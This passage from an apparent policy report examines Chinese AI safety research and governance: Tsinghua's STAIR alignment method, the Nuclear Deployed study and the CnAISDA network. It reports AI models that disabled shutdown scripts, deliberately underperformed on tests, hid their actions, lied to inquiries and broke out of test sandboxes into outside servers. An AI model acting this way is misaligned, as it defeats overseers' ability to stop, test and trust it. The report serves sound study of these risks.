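| DPO | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

DPO and SACPO made Llama safer but less helpful, while STAIR improved both safety and helpfulness. Results for Qwen were similar, apart from a small loss in mathematics. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only STAIR used reasoning written by GPT-4o. The first stage raised Llama's resistance from 0.41 to 0.65, about half the total improvement, but the rest came from the model's own data.

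In an optional third stage, the model generates several answers and a second model, trained on the same searches, picks the best. With about eight times the computation, this raised resistance to 0.94, level with Claude 3.5. DeepSeek's R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored only 0.31.

All these models are now old, and the score covers just two kinds of attack. The researchers also included some disguised requests in the training data. People who know how STAIR works might find a disguise that defeats it, as has happened with many earlier defences.

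### A model that marks its own work

Another weakness of STAIR is that the model scores the safety of its own answers. If it fails to detect that an answer is dangerous, it will give the answer a high score and learn to produce more like it. There is no answer key for safety to check these scores against, as there was for the mathematics problems AIR and ByteDance used in DAPO.

This approach may be tolerable when the concern is misuse. A small model with no hidden aims will make mistakes, but researchers can find many of them by testing. The approach would be much riskier when the concern is loss of control, because a model that was good at deceiving people would be assessing its own honesty.

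STAIR is therefore alignment research, but mainly a defence against misuse. In *Nuclear Deployed*, the danger came from the agent's own choice of how to do its job, not from a malicious request. A model that has learned to check for bad intentions in its user might not detect the harm in its own plan.

Still, both studies found that reasoning can make a model less safe. Telling Llama to reason step by step, without further training, slightly reduced its resistance to disguised requests, from 0.41 to 0.38. Xu and colleagues found that models built for reasoning could be more dangerous. Reasoning seems to help a model do whatever its training has taught it to value. STAIR teaches a model to consider harm while it reasons, which might also make it a better commander in the war scenarios. Researchers at the College could test this by giving a STAIR-trained agent Xu's scenarios.

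### Whose research is it?

STAIR probably came more from the circle of Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua AI pioneer, than from Yao's, though Yao's college can reasonably claim some of the credit. Its authors come from Tsinghua, Beihang University, Alibaba and two AI companies, Baichuan and RealAI. Dong and the last-named author, Jun Zhu, list both Tsinghua and RealAI, where Zhang Bo is chief scientist.

The College does claim this work. Speaking as a member of the College, Yinpeng Dong introduced *STAIR* in a talk published by FAR.AI. Zhang and colleagues published the paper at ICML 2025, a leading conference on machine learning. By December 2025 Tsinghua University had listed nine items on the College's English news page. Most were about students, prizes and ceremonies, and only two reported research papers. One was about an efficient model for phones and other devices. The other, evidently about *STAIR*,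 was headlined as the "next step" in the safety of large models. Two papers are too few to show much about the College's priorities, but its publicists do consider safety research worth promoting.

A young college can also change direction easily. According to Tsinghua University, students there spend time in several research groups before choosing one. A safety group could therefore attract students who came to work on robots, but it could just as easily lose students to robotics.

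### Yao as an author

Yao's best-known paper on AI risk is "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress". Tsinghua names him, Bengio and Hinton as the lead authors in its announcement, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The announcement doesn't list who wrote what, and the three, all Turing Award winners, may come first partly because they are famous. The paper is an argument about what companies and governments should do. It contains no new experiment or method, so it isn't technical safety research.

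Yao also helped to describe the system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The system is technical, but it defends against people who want to build a biological weapon and would not stop an AI agent that ignores its instructions.

Yao may have written other papers on risk, but neither of these two deals with the lack of theoretical guarantees he complained about in Shanghai. STAIR doesn't either, although Zhang and colleagues prove in it that their formula scores answers in the right order. They can't prove that a model trained with the formula will give a safe answer to the next request, which is the guarantee Yao wants.

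"AI safety theory" at the College would be the obvious place to look for one. A theorist might begin with a simple agent that can take only a few actions, rather than a language model, and ask what a supervisor would have to observe to detect every lie. This is close to the questions about communication and secrecy that made Yao famous. He could share the work with his students, since those who choose him as an adviser are likely to be good at proofs.

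### What came of the dialogues

In March 2026, the Safe AI Forum held a seminar with Yao and others at the College of AI. Tsinghua IIIS reported on the seminar but named no joint project, exchange of researchers or new post.

Yao's institutions have also helped run events for CnAISDA, a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. On 18 July 2026, three days after the hub's opening, IIIS co-hosted a private workshop organised by CnAISDA on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Its subject was close to that of the London statement, which Yao had signed in April. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute had earlier helped run an event for the network in Paris on progress in AI and its applications, according to Tsinghua University's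 *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

Joint research that began with the dialogues is harder to find. Yao and Zhang wrote the *Science* paper with Bengio, Russell's closest ally in IDAIS, but an early version came out in October 2023, the month of the first meeting, so work on it must have begun before then. One author of *Nuclear Deployed*, Xiaojian Li, gives an email address at Berkeley, where Russell works, but Berkeley is a very large university and nothing else connects the study with Russell. Dong's talk for FAR.AI more plausibly resulted from the dialogues, since FAR.AI helped organise the first one, but the talk too may have come about independently.

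If the hub does invite foreign scholars, their visits will be a better test of its work. A visitor who stays for six months and publishes with a Tsinghua student would do more for research than another evening of discussion.

### More papers than money

Yao's institutions do best on the fourth of the five signs of funded research, papers on loss of control. *Nuclear Deployed* qualifies under any reasonable definition, because it measures whether agents obey a refusal and whether they lie to an inquiry. One good paper isn't a research programme, but AIR's 2025 newsletters don't mention any papers on loss of control.

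The hub is a named programme at Tsinghua, though it may not be Yao's. The College employs Dong, whose work on refusals is plainly safety research, but it may have hired Dong as a good computer scientist rather than to fill a safety post. The hub's places for visitors and young researchers would be stronger evidence of hiring for safety if they come with salaries.

There are no public figures for funding or computing power, but neither of the two main studies would have needed much. Xu and colleagues trained no models and only had existing ones write text to one another. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at most a quarter the size of the model AIR and ByteDance used for DAPO. It is good that useful safety research can be this cheap, but it means the papers are little evidence of how much their institutions are willing to spend. Studying deception in a frontier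 model would cost more, especially if researchers had to train it in several ways to see what makes it lie.

The last sign is use by developers or evaluators. The best candidate is RealSafe-R1, a safer version of DeepSeek-R1 that Dong presented as a success for STAIR's approach. It shows that the approach can work on a model that many people use. The sign would be fully met only if DeepSeek adopted the method itself or a testing body made *Nuclear Deployed* part of its pre-release checks.

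## Have their warnings changed Chinese institutions and policy?

Yao and two Tsinghua colleagues, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which does little beyond representing China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. The scientists' effect on policy is harder to establish. Official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI have become much stronger since 2023, and Xi Jinping gave one in July 2026. The scientists probably supplied some of the ideas, but the government had other reasons to worry about control, and it still refuses to slow AI development.

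### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Some leading Chinese experts soon wanted one for China too. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) use dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents to describe what followed.

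In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a BAAI conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders included the supervision of AI *anquan* in their plans for the next five years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent such an institute. Zeng Yi, the scientist who later argued in People's Daily for slowing down slightly, had announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June.

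CnAISDA, which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a coalition of existing institutions, and the government did not choose one over the others. Tsinghua University lists itself among the founders, with Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, CAICT and CCID, are research bodies under the industry ministry. CAICT tests AI models, but CCID exists to promote industry and has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may handle administration or represent the interests of development. The network's name also balances safety and development, with safety first in the English version and development first in the Chinese.

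### What Yao, Xue and Fu contribute

Yao brings scientific prestige. Xi publicly praised his work in a letter in 2024, and the Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the launch in Paris. Some of Yao's warnings are blunter than his remarks about missing theoretical guarantees. Singer and colleagues report that at the World AI Conference in July 2024 he called AI a new species far more powerful than people and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for international limits on AI.

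Xue Lan runs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, one of which is that AI should always be under human control.

Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Her name doesn't appear on CnAISDA's website, but she presented the network in Paris and in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of a safety institute. In the article she asked the great AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, arguing that although they may be easier to misuse, outsiders can find their faults more easily.

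Singer and colleagues profile four people as builders of the network. The fourth is Zeng, and Zhang Ya-Qin is not included. Zhang's closest comparable role was senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that Bengio leads.

### Mostly representation

Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the CnAISDA network's main function was to represent China abroad. It seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas Britain had given its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for a foreign audience.

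The text CnAISDA presented in Paris is mainly about cooperation, with the United Nations at the centre. In a passage close to the statement Yao and others had signed in Venice five months earlier, the network asks scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is weaker because it mentions red lines and early warnings but not thresholds. The network also encourages countries to invest more in safety technology, without suggesting a third or any other share.

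CnAISDA's members do the testing, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT had all evaluated models before the network existed. On 10 February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and self-awareness in models, as well as older subjects such as harmful content, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. So a state-backed tester now examines models for behaviour that the Beijing and Shanghai signatories feared. But CAICT launched the benchmark in 2024 and may well have expanded it without CnAISDA's help.

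CnAISDA's workshop of 18 July 2026, on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, was more technical than the Paris launch. Yao opened it by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning that people who rely on AI may lose the ability to think for themselves. He also described his Tsinghua colleagues' progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. Wei Xu, one of the researchers behind *Nuclear Deployed*, spoke about benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an AI system's safety is. Xue discussed how to assess countries' AI capabilities.

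More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. The research came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, and CnAISDA provided the audience. Tsinghua University says CnAISDA will continue to advance research on evaluation, but it doesn't mention any test the network has run.

CnAISDA can still be useful, because a British evaluator who wants to compare methods with Chinese colleagues now knows whom to contact. But foreign institutes can learn only what its members choose to show them, and CnAISDA has no power to inspect a Chinese company's model.

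### Loss of control in official language

Chinese officials were talking about control of AI before CnAISDA existed. MIRI has collected many of their statements, as has The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). AI Safety in China covered Ding Xuexiang's speech in Davos, and its *World AI Conference Recap* covered Li Qiang's in Shanghai.

| Date | Source | On control |
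|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations | People must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments" |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control |
| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | A driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | People should always control AI |
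| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | A new principle of "preventing loss of control" |

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he asked countries to ensure that AI "is always under human control" and to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a closed Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general.

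Arcesati doubted that Xi meant what safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Most of the speech was about growth and cooperation. The foreign ministry also left the phrase "loss of control" out of its summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), though it kept the demand for human control.

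On 14 September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee, released the third version of its safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for people to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will escape human foresight and control.

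They also describe models that, when told to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. One group broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into a real outside system. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model or to trust its test results. This matches what the IDAIS scientists mean by loss of control, including deception. It appears in a long list of risks that also includes biased training data and foreign restrictions on chip supplies.

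The most alarming statement appeared two months later, on 16 November, in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

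According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, according to the same post, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Qing spends far more of the essay on unequal access to AI, slow international negotiations and the export controls of "individual countries".

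### The case for the scientists

Some of these scientists have unusually good access to power. Xue advises the cabinet, Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry, and Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. After that briefing the leadership warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought the people around CnAISDA might be influencing the leaders' thinking. Xi asked for the same three measures in his speech fifteen months later.

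The best documentary link to policy is through Xue, whose committee's 2021 norms use almost the same words as Xi's 2026 speech about keeping AI always under human control. But this is evidence of Xue's influence, not that of the dialogues, which began two years after the norms. A Party official could also easily have written the phrase without help.

The timing of the first framework fits the dialogues better. Yao and Zhang signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and six months later TC260 described a future AI that copies itself and seeks power, which two of those lines address. The drafters also wrote that AI might develop self-awareness, which isn't in the red lines, so they must have had other sources or ideas of their own.

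Scientists also helped explain the policy after it was introduced. When the principle of "preventing loss of control" appeared in 2025, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a commentary for the regulator's website, China Daily reported. Wang called the change a "major leap" and said it aimed to protect, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity. The regulator evidently trusts the laboratory enough to publish Wang's commentary, but it may have asked for it after deciding on the policy.

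CnAISDA is stronger evidence of their influence. Its founders included catastrophic and existential risks in its first public text, although interest in catastrophic risk was declining abroad by early 2025. France and India launched their own institutes that January without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. If Chinese officials had merely been copying other countries, they would probably have left such risks out too. The founders most likely included them because people like Yao, Xue and Zeng had been worried about them for years.

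### Other explanations

The dialogues can't have given Chinese diplomats the idea that humans could lose control of AI. Three months before the first meeting in Oxford, the Chinese diplomat Zhang Jun gave a speech at the United Nations in which he asked for a stop button for AI and compared it to "a runaway wild horse".

Foreign institutes and summits explain much of the rest of CnAISDA's origins. It is China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, which came first, and the Paris summit provided an occasion to launch it. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the network mainly to take part in global discussions.

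Diplomacy is also a good explanation for the timing of Xi's speech. He used it to celebrate the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and to offer developing countries 5,000 training places. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that a country can't credibly lead on AI without addressing the concerns other countries share. She added that Chinese officials had paid little attention to the safety of the underlying models while those models lagged behind, but that this changed as the models approached the frontier.

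In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested on hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers. Within days of OpenAI's admission, Zhong Yan discussed the case on *Qiushi*'s website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"?* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?", 2026). In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

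The OpenAI case is almost certainly the intrusion that TC260's drafters describe, and the "signs" in *Qiushi* may also refer to it. But it came too late to explain Xi's speech, which he gave in the middle of the same month and whose text must have been ready earlier. Anthropic's Mythos model, an earlier shock, may have mattered more. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, it had put AI safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing by May 2026. Neither event can explain the principle about loss of control that TC260 adopted in September 2025.

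The oldest explanation is the state's concern with security. Officials have long wanted technology to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and AI Safety in China noted the growing place of AI safety in national security planning in early 2025. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen also warned that American models threatened China's critical infrastructure. A minister with these worries would see the need for control even without warnings from computer scientists.

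Academic debate about AI governance is intense but apparently has limited effect on policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. AI Safety in China reported that a leading state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

### What would tell them apart

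Timing alone can't show whether the scientists influenced policy. Suppose official warnings like these had a 90% chance of appearing if the scientists were influential and a 70% chance if they were not. Someone who first put the probability of influence at 50% should then raise it to only 56%, because the warnings were likely either way.

Records of who drafted what would help far more. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that worked on the third framework, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre, and mentions other research institutes and companies without naming them. An early draft with comments from Yao or Xue, or a memorandum from one of them with a leader's reply, would be close to proof of influence. Unusual wording would be the next best evidence. If a Chinese rule required a person's "explicit approval and help"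 before a system improved itself, the drafters would almost certainly have read the Beijing red lines.

The explanations also predict different behaviour. If diplomacy were the whole reason, officials would have warned mainly foreign audiences. The *Qiushi* essay counts against that view because it appeared in Chinese in the Party's own journal, although its subject is international governance. The framework is weaker evidence. It has practical guidelines for developers and users, but TC260 published it with a full English version. If security in the older sense were the main reason, new rules would concentrate on banned content, hackers and dependence on foreign technology. If the scientists had persuaded the government, it would make developers test models for deception and resistance to shutdown before release, and would block the release of any that failed.

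China has taken some modest steps in this direction. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 published guidance in September 2025 on responding to AI emergencies, but AI Safety in China found that it didn't explicitly address frontier risks.

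None of the three frameworks is binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng, in an interview for the television programme *News 1+1*, compared the latest one to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the second might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. If so, scientists who influence a framework may also influence rules that come years later, so it is too early to say that they have failed.

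Yao, Xue and Fu appear to have done a lot to create CnAISDA and to make catastrophic risk a respectable subject in Beijing. They probably also influenced how officials describe loss of control. There is no good evidence that Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin personally brought about any binding rule on companies.

### Warning without slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers warned that AI could escape human control, and the company's chief executive called for a slower pace of development. Rao reported that Beijing issued its own warnings the same month but dismissed the American calls to slow down. The state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic.

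The official texts consistently call for developing AI as well as controlling its risks. TC260's drafters describe models that refuse to shut down, but in the same framework they call promoting AI innovation the "first priority". After the Hugging Face intrusion, Zhong wrote that the answer was to govern AI faster, and certainly not to refuse to develop or use it. In a 27 November article on *Qiushi*'s website, the journal's editors asked for red lines that nobody may cross and for reasonable room to experiment. Xi wants the "fine steed of AI" to gallop both fast and steadily.

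This is close to Zhang Ya-Qin's advice to "simultaneously develop and govern". The scientists may have persuaded the government, or they may have learned to give warnings it was willing to hear. The red lines that Zhang and Yao signed, which ban unapproved self-improvement, are stricter than anything in these texts. Zhipu, whose head also signed them, now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

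Agreement with Washington could make restraint easier, since each government fears that the other will keep going if it holds back. Donald Trump said on 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said the two sides had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

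## Who pays for safety research, and what holds it back?

How much China spends on AI safety research is not public, nor is the share that reaches Tsinghua. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute and Andrew Yao's three institutions seem to draw on university, government and company money, but none has announced a safety budget. Even so, Chinese researchers now publish nearly four times as many papers on frontier AI safety as they did two years ago.

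Research on loss of control lags mainly because funders have had other priorities. Companies wanted products and regulators cared most about what chatbots say, though both priorities began to change in 2026. Scarce computing power and a lack of donors also hold the work back, though less. The shortage is not unique to China, since no leading Western developer is known to spend a third of its research budget on safety either.

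### Four institutions without a safety budget

AIR publicises its work with ByteDance, GDS and Xiaomi's foundation, and its state-funded project on device standards, but does not disclose how much money is involved. A joint laboratory might provide funding, computing time or only collaborators.

IIIS and the College of AI belong to Tsinghua, a public university that presumably pays their professors. Government grants cover much of the research. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute probably gets part of its income from the city, whose science commission assesses it, and may also get some from partners such as Huawei and Tencent.

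Neither the four institutions nor the new Qingzhi hub has a public budget line for safety. They may still spend money on it that can't be identified, because a university's accounts record the salary of a professor who studies deception in the same way as that of a professor who studies robots.

City governments expect something in return for their funding. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), four analysts describe China's AI industry around the time of the World AI Conference in July. Their reports, published by the Asia Society, an American organisation, rest largely on conversations with unnamed people. According to Alvin Wang Graylin, superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A robot company can help with the first three, but a paper showing that a model deceives its supervisors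 helps with innovation at most, so a city official has little reason to ask for such a paper.

### Counting papers instead

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 technical papers on frontier safety a month in the six months before its release in May. Concordia's 2026 edition reports about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is a rise of 58% in ten months. Growth rates based on single months are unreliable because researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, but a rise from 15 to 57 is too large to be explained by timing alone.

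Concordia's list of key research groups grew from 11 to 28, and 20 of the 28 are at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten, or roughly six of those published in April. Universities therefore already do much of this work, which weakens the argument that a university institute is the wrong place for it.

Many of the papers aren't about loss of control. In 2024 Concordia's examples included making models forget dangerous knowledge and limiting misuse in biology and chemistry, alongside tests for power seeking. Some groups do study loss of control directly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law and proposes defences against both attackers and systems that get out of control. The project's tests have covered deception, self-copying and collusion between models.

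In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, who co-chaired the Beijing dialogue, said global investment in the systems needed to keep AI under control was far from adequate, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). He wanted developers to put more effort into testing models and less into extending what they can do. He also said most research funding for nuclear power plants now goes to safety, to prevent another Chernobyl.

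By that standard, even the third that he and the other Beijing signatories requested looks modest. But nuclear power is a mature technology, and plant owners pay for safety research partly because regulators won't license their plants otherwise. AI developers don't yet face such strict regulation, and Zhang Hongjiang said that commercial competition makes AI harder to control than nuclear power.

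### Safer against criminals, no safer against itself

Concordia AI also tests models. Its risk monitor covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and has plotted 47 frontier models from several countries, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Concordia AI scores each model for capability and safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index.

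In a simplified version, risk is capability multiplied by one minus safety. A model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 0.7 has a risk of 40 × 0.3 = 12. If its successor has a capability of 60 and the same safety score, the risk is 60 × 0.3 = 18, which is 50% higher. To keep the risk at 12, the developer would have to raise the safety score to 0.8. Risk therefore grows whenever capability rises while safety stagnates.

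The earlier results in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* follow this pattern. Over a year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Models that reason before answering were much more capable than others but only about as safe.

These are record highs, so one reckless developer can push them up. The risk of loss of control rose most sharply in Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's xAI. The cyberattack, biology and chemistry risks from DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell. Risks from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low throughout.

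By the first quarter of 2026, misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, according to the headline on the results in *AI Safety in China* that May (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). An August update showed that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the monitor in July, so part of that rise may come from a change in the tests.

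The split in the first quarter makes sense. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, and can measure progress by counting refusals. Deception is much harder to train away or to count. Companies also have stronger reasons to stop criminal misuse, because victims complain and governments notice. But the monitor covers American models as well as Chinese ones, so the split isn't evidence of a specifically Chinese problem.

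### Partners pay for products

A company that pays for university research usually wants something it can use. That would explain much of AIR's output, which includes a driving system, a cooling controller and a better way to train language models. Developers also have less money to spare than their fame suggests. Graylin reports that text chatbots earn little within China and that foreign customers now account for much of the industry's growth.

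ByteDance, which shares a laboratory with AIR, is now paying for safety research. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) cites an internal email about a new department for alignment and preparedness in Seed, the company's AI research unit. Seed wants to hire ten researchers from around the world and promises long-term investment, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

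Ten people is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size, but four researchers were enough to write *Nuclear Deployed*. The department is also an obvious partner for AIR in work on control. However, ByteDance might keep this work in-house and continue paying the university for capability research. AIR could then lose its safety-minded students to its own sponsor.

Foreign customers may also create demand for safety testing. A bank in Singapore that wants to use a Chinese AI agent on its accounts will probably ask who has tested it. As Chinese developers come to depend on such customers, they will need these tests to sell their products, and an industrial institute like AIR could do the testing without changing its mission.

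### What regulators can punish

People close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The authorities mainly check that a model avoids politically sensitive subjects, and pay less attention to weapons. Graylin thinks foreign proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win much support from them.

Two research organisations reported in July that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). China has had rules on AI-generated content since 2023, but its safety framework is not binding. A company with only one engineer to spare will therefore assign that engineer to the mandatory tests rather than to voluntary safety work.

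Paul Triolo attended the same conference and took a more hopeful view. He describes a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that evaluate advanced models, and says *anquan* is beginning to mean what Western researchers mean by "safety". One leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me".

Triolo and Graylin may well both be right about the people they met. Triolo spoke on a panel about international cooperation, which likely drew officials and scientists who care about it, while Graylin spoke with developers and people close to the regulators. Their reports are good evidence that both attitudes exist in China, but they don't establish which is more common because neither includes any counts.

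The standards bodies' work suggests that the official definition of AI safety is widening. AI Safety in China reported that a new group on AI safety standards met in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, who asked it to anticipate frontier risks. Its vice-chairs come from bodies with more traditional concerns, including a police research institute and the national centre for responding to cyberattacks. TC260, the national standards committee, listed the safety of AI agents among its priorities for the year. It later published a 90-page study of agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* treats the study as a move towards more systematic rules.

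So far, developers face few consequences when their models fail tests for loss of control. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect official approval. If a failed test could delay a release, companies would pay for research into why models fail. Graylin says the Chinese government owns part of DeepSeek. If so, it could ask for such research as a shareholder, without passing a law.

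### Passing the test

Graylin reports that developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Most treat safety as an obligation rather than a research subject, and loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a state-backed tester, invites companies to register for safety assessments that lead to certificates.

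This attitude affects research funding. A company that wants a certificate will pay for whatever raises its score, but it won't pay for research showing that the test is worthless because models recognise it and behave better than they otherwise would. Scientists worried about loss of control need that kind of result.

Until recently, few developers published much about safety. One analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). That figure probably makes the industry look worse than it is, since many of the releases must have been small models or minor updates that hardly needed a report.

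The leading companies have since improved. According to Thorbecke, Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to publish outside evaluations of frontier risks, in an 81-page report on its Hy4 model. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot weakened its latest model's hacking abilities, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages.

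The government has announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, so all this may be early compliance. But no current rule is known to have forced DeepSeek to ask whether its model could escape, and a company that buys such an assessment creates work for people who can do it. The motive matters less than whether DeepSeek would publish a bad result and delay the model's release.

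### Too far behind to worry?

Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, offered another explanation when he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies debate. He said Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel that risk (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

This description is a poor guide to 2026, though it was fair in 2023, when Chinese models were well behind and a developer could reasonably leave the study of runaway agents to OpenAI. Thorbecke notes that Chinese companies have put significantly more resources into agents than their American rivals have, and that DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper warning that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early components of loss of control that researchers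 can already measure.

Xu's advice also gets the order wrong, because control research takes years and a company that waits until it feels the danger will start too late. Many signatories of the IDAIS statements would presumably say the same about their own governments.

### Would more chips help?

Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe. Huawei's processors are about two generations behind the best, so Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad. Their engineers also spend time adapting software to Chinese chips. Graylin's sources argue that a laboratory short of both chips and engineers will do less testing.

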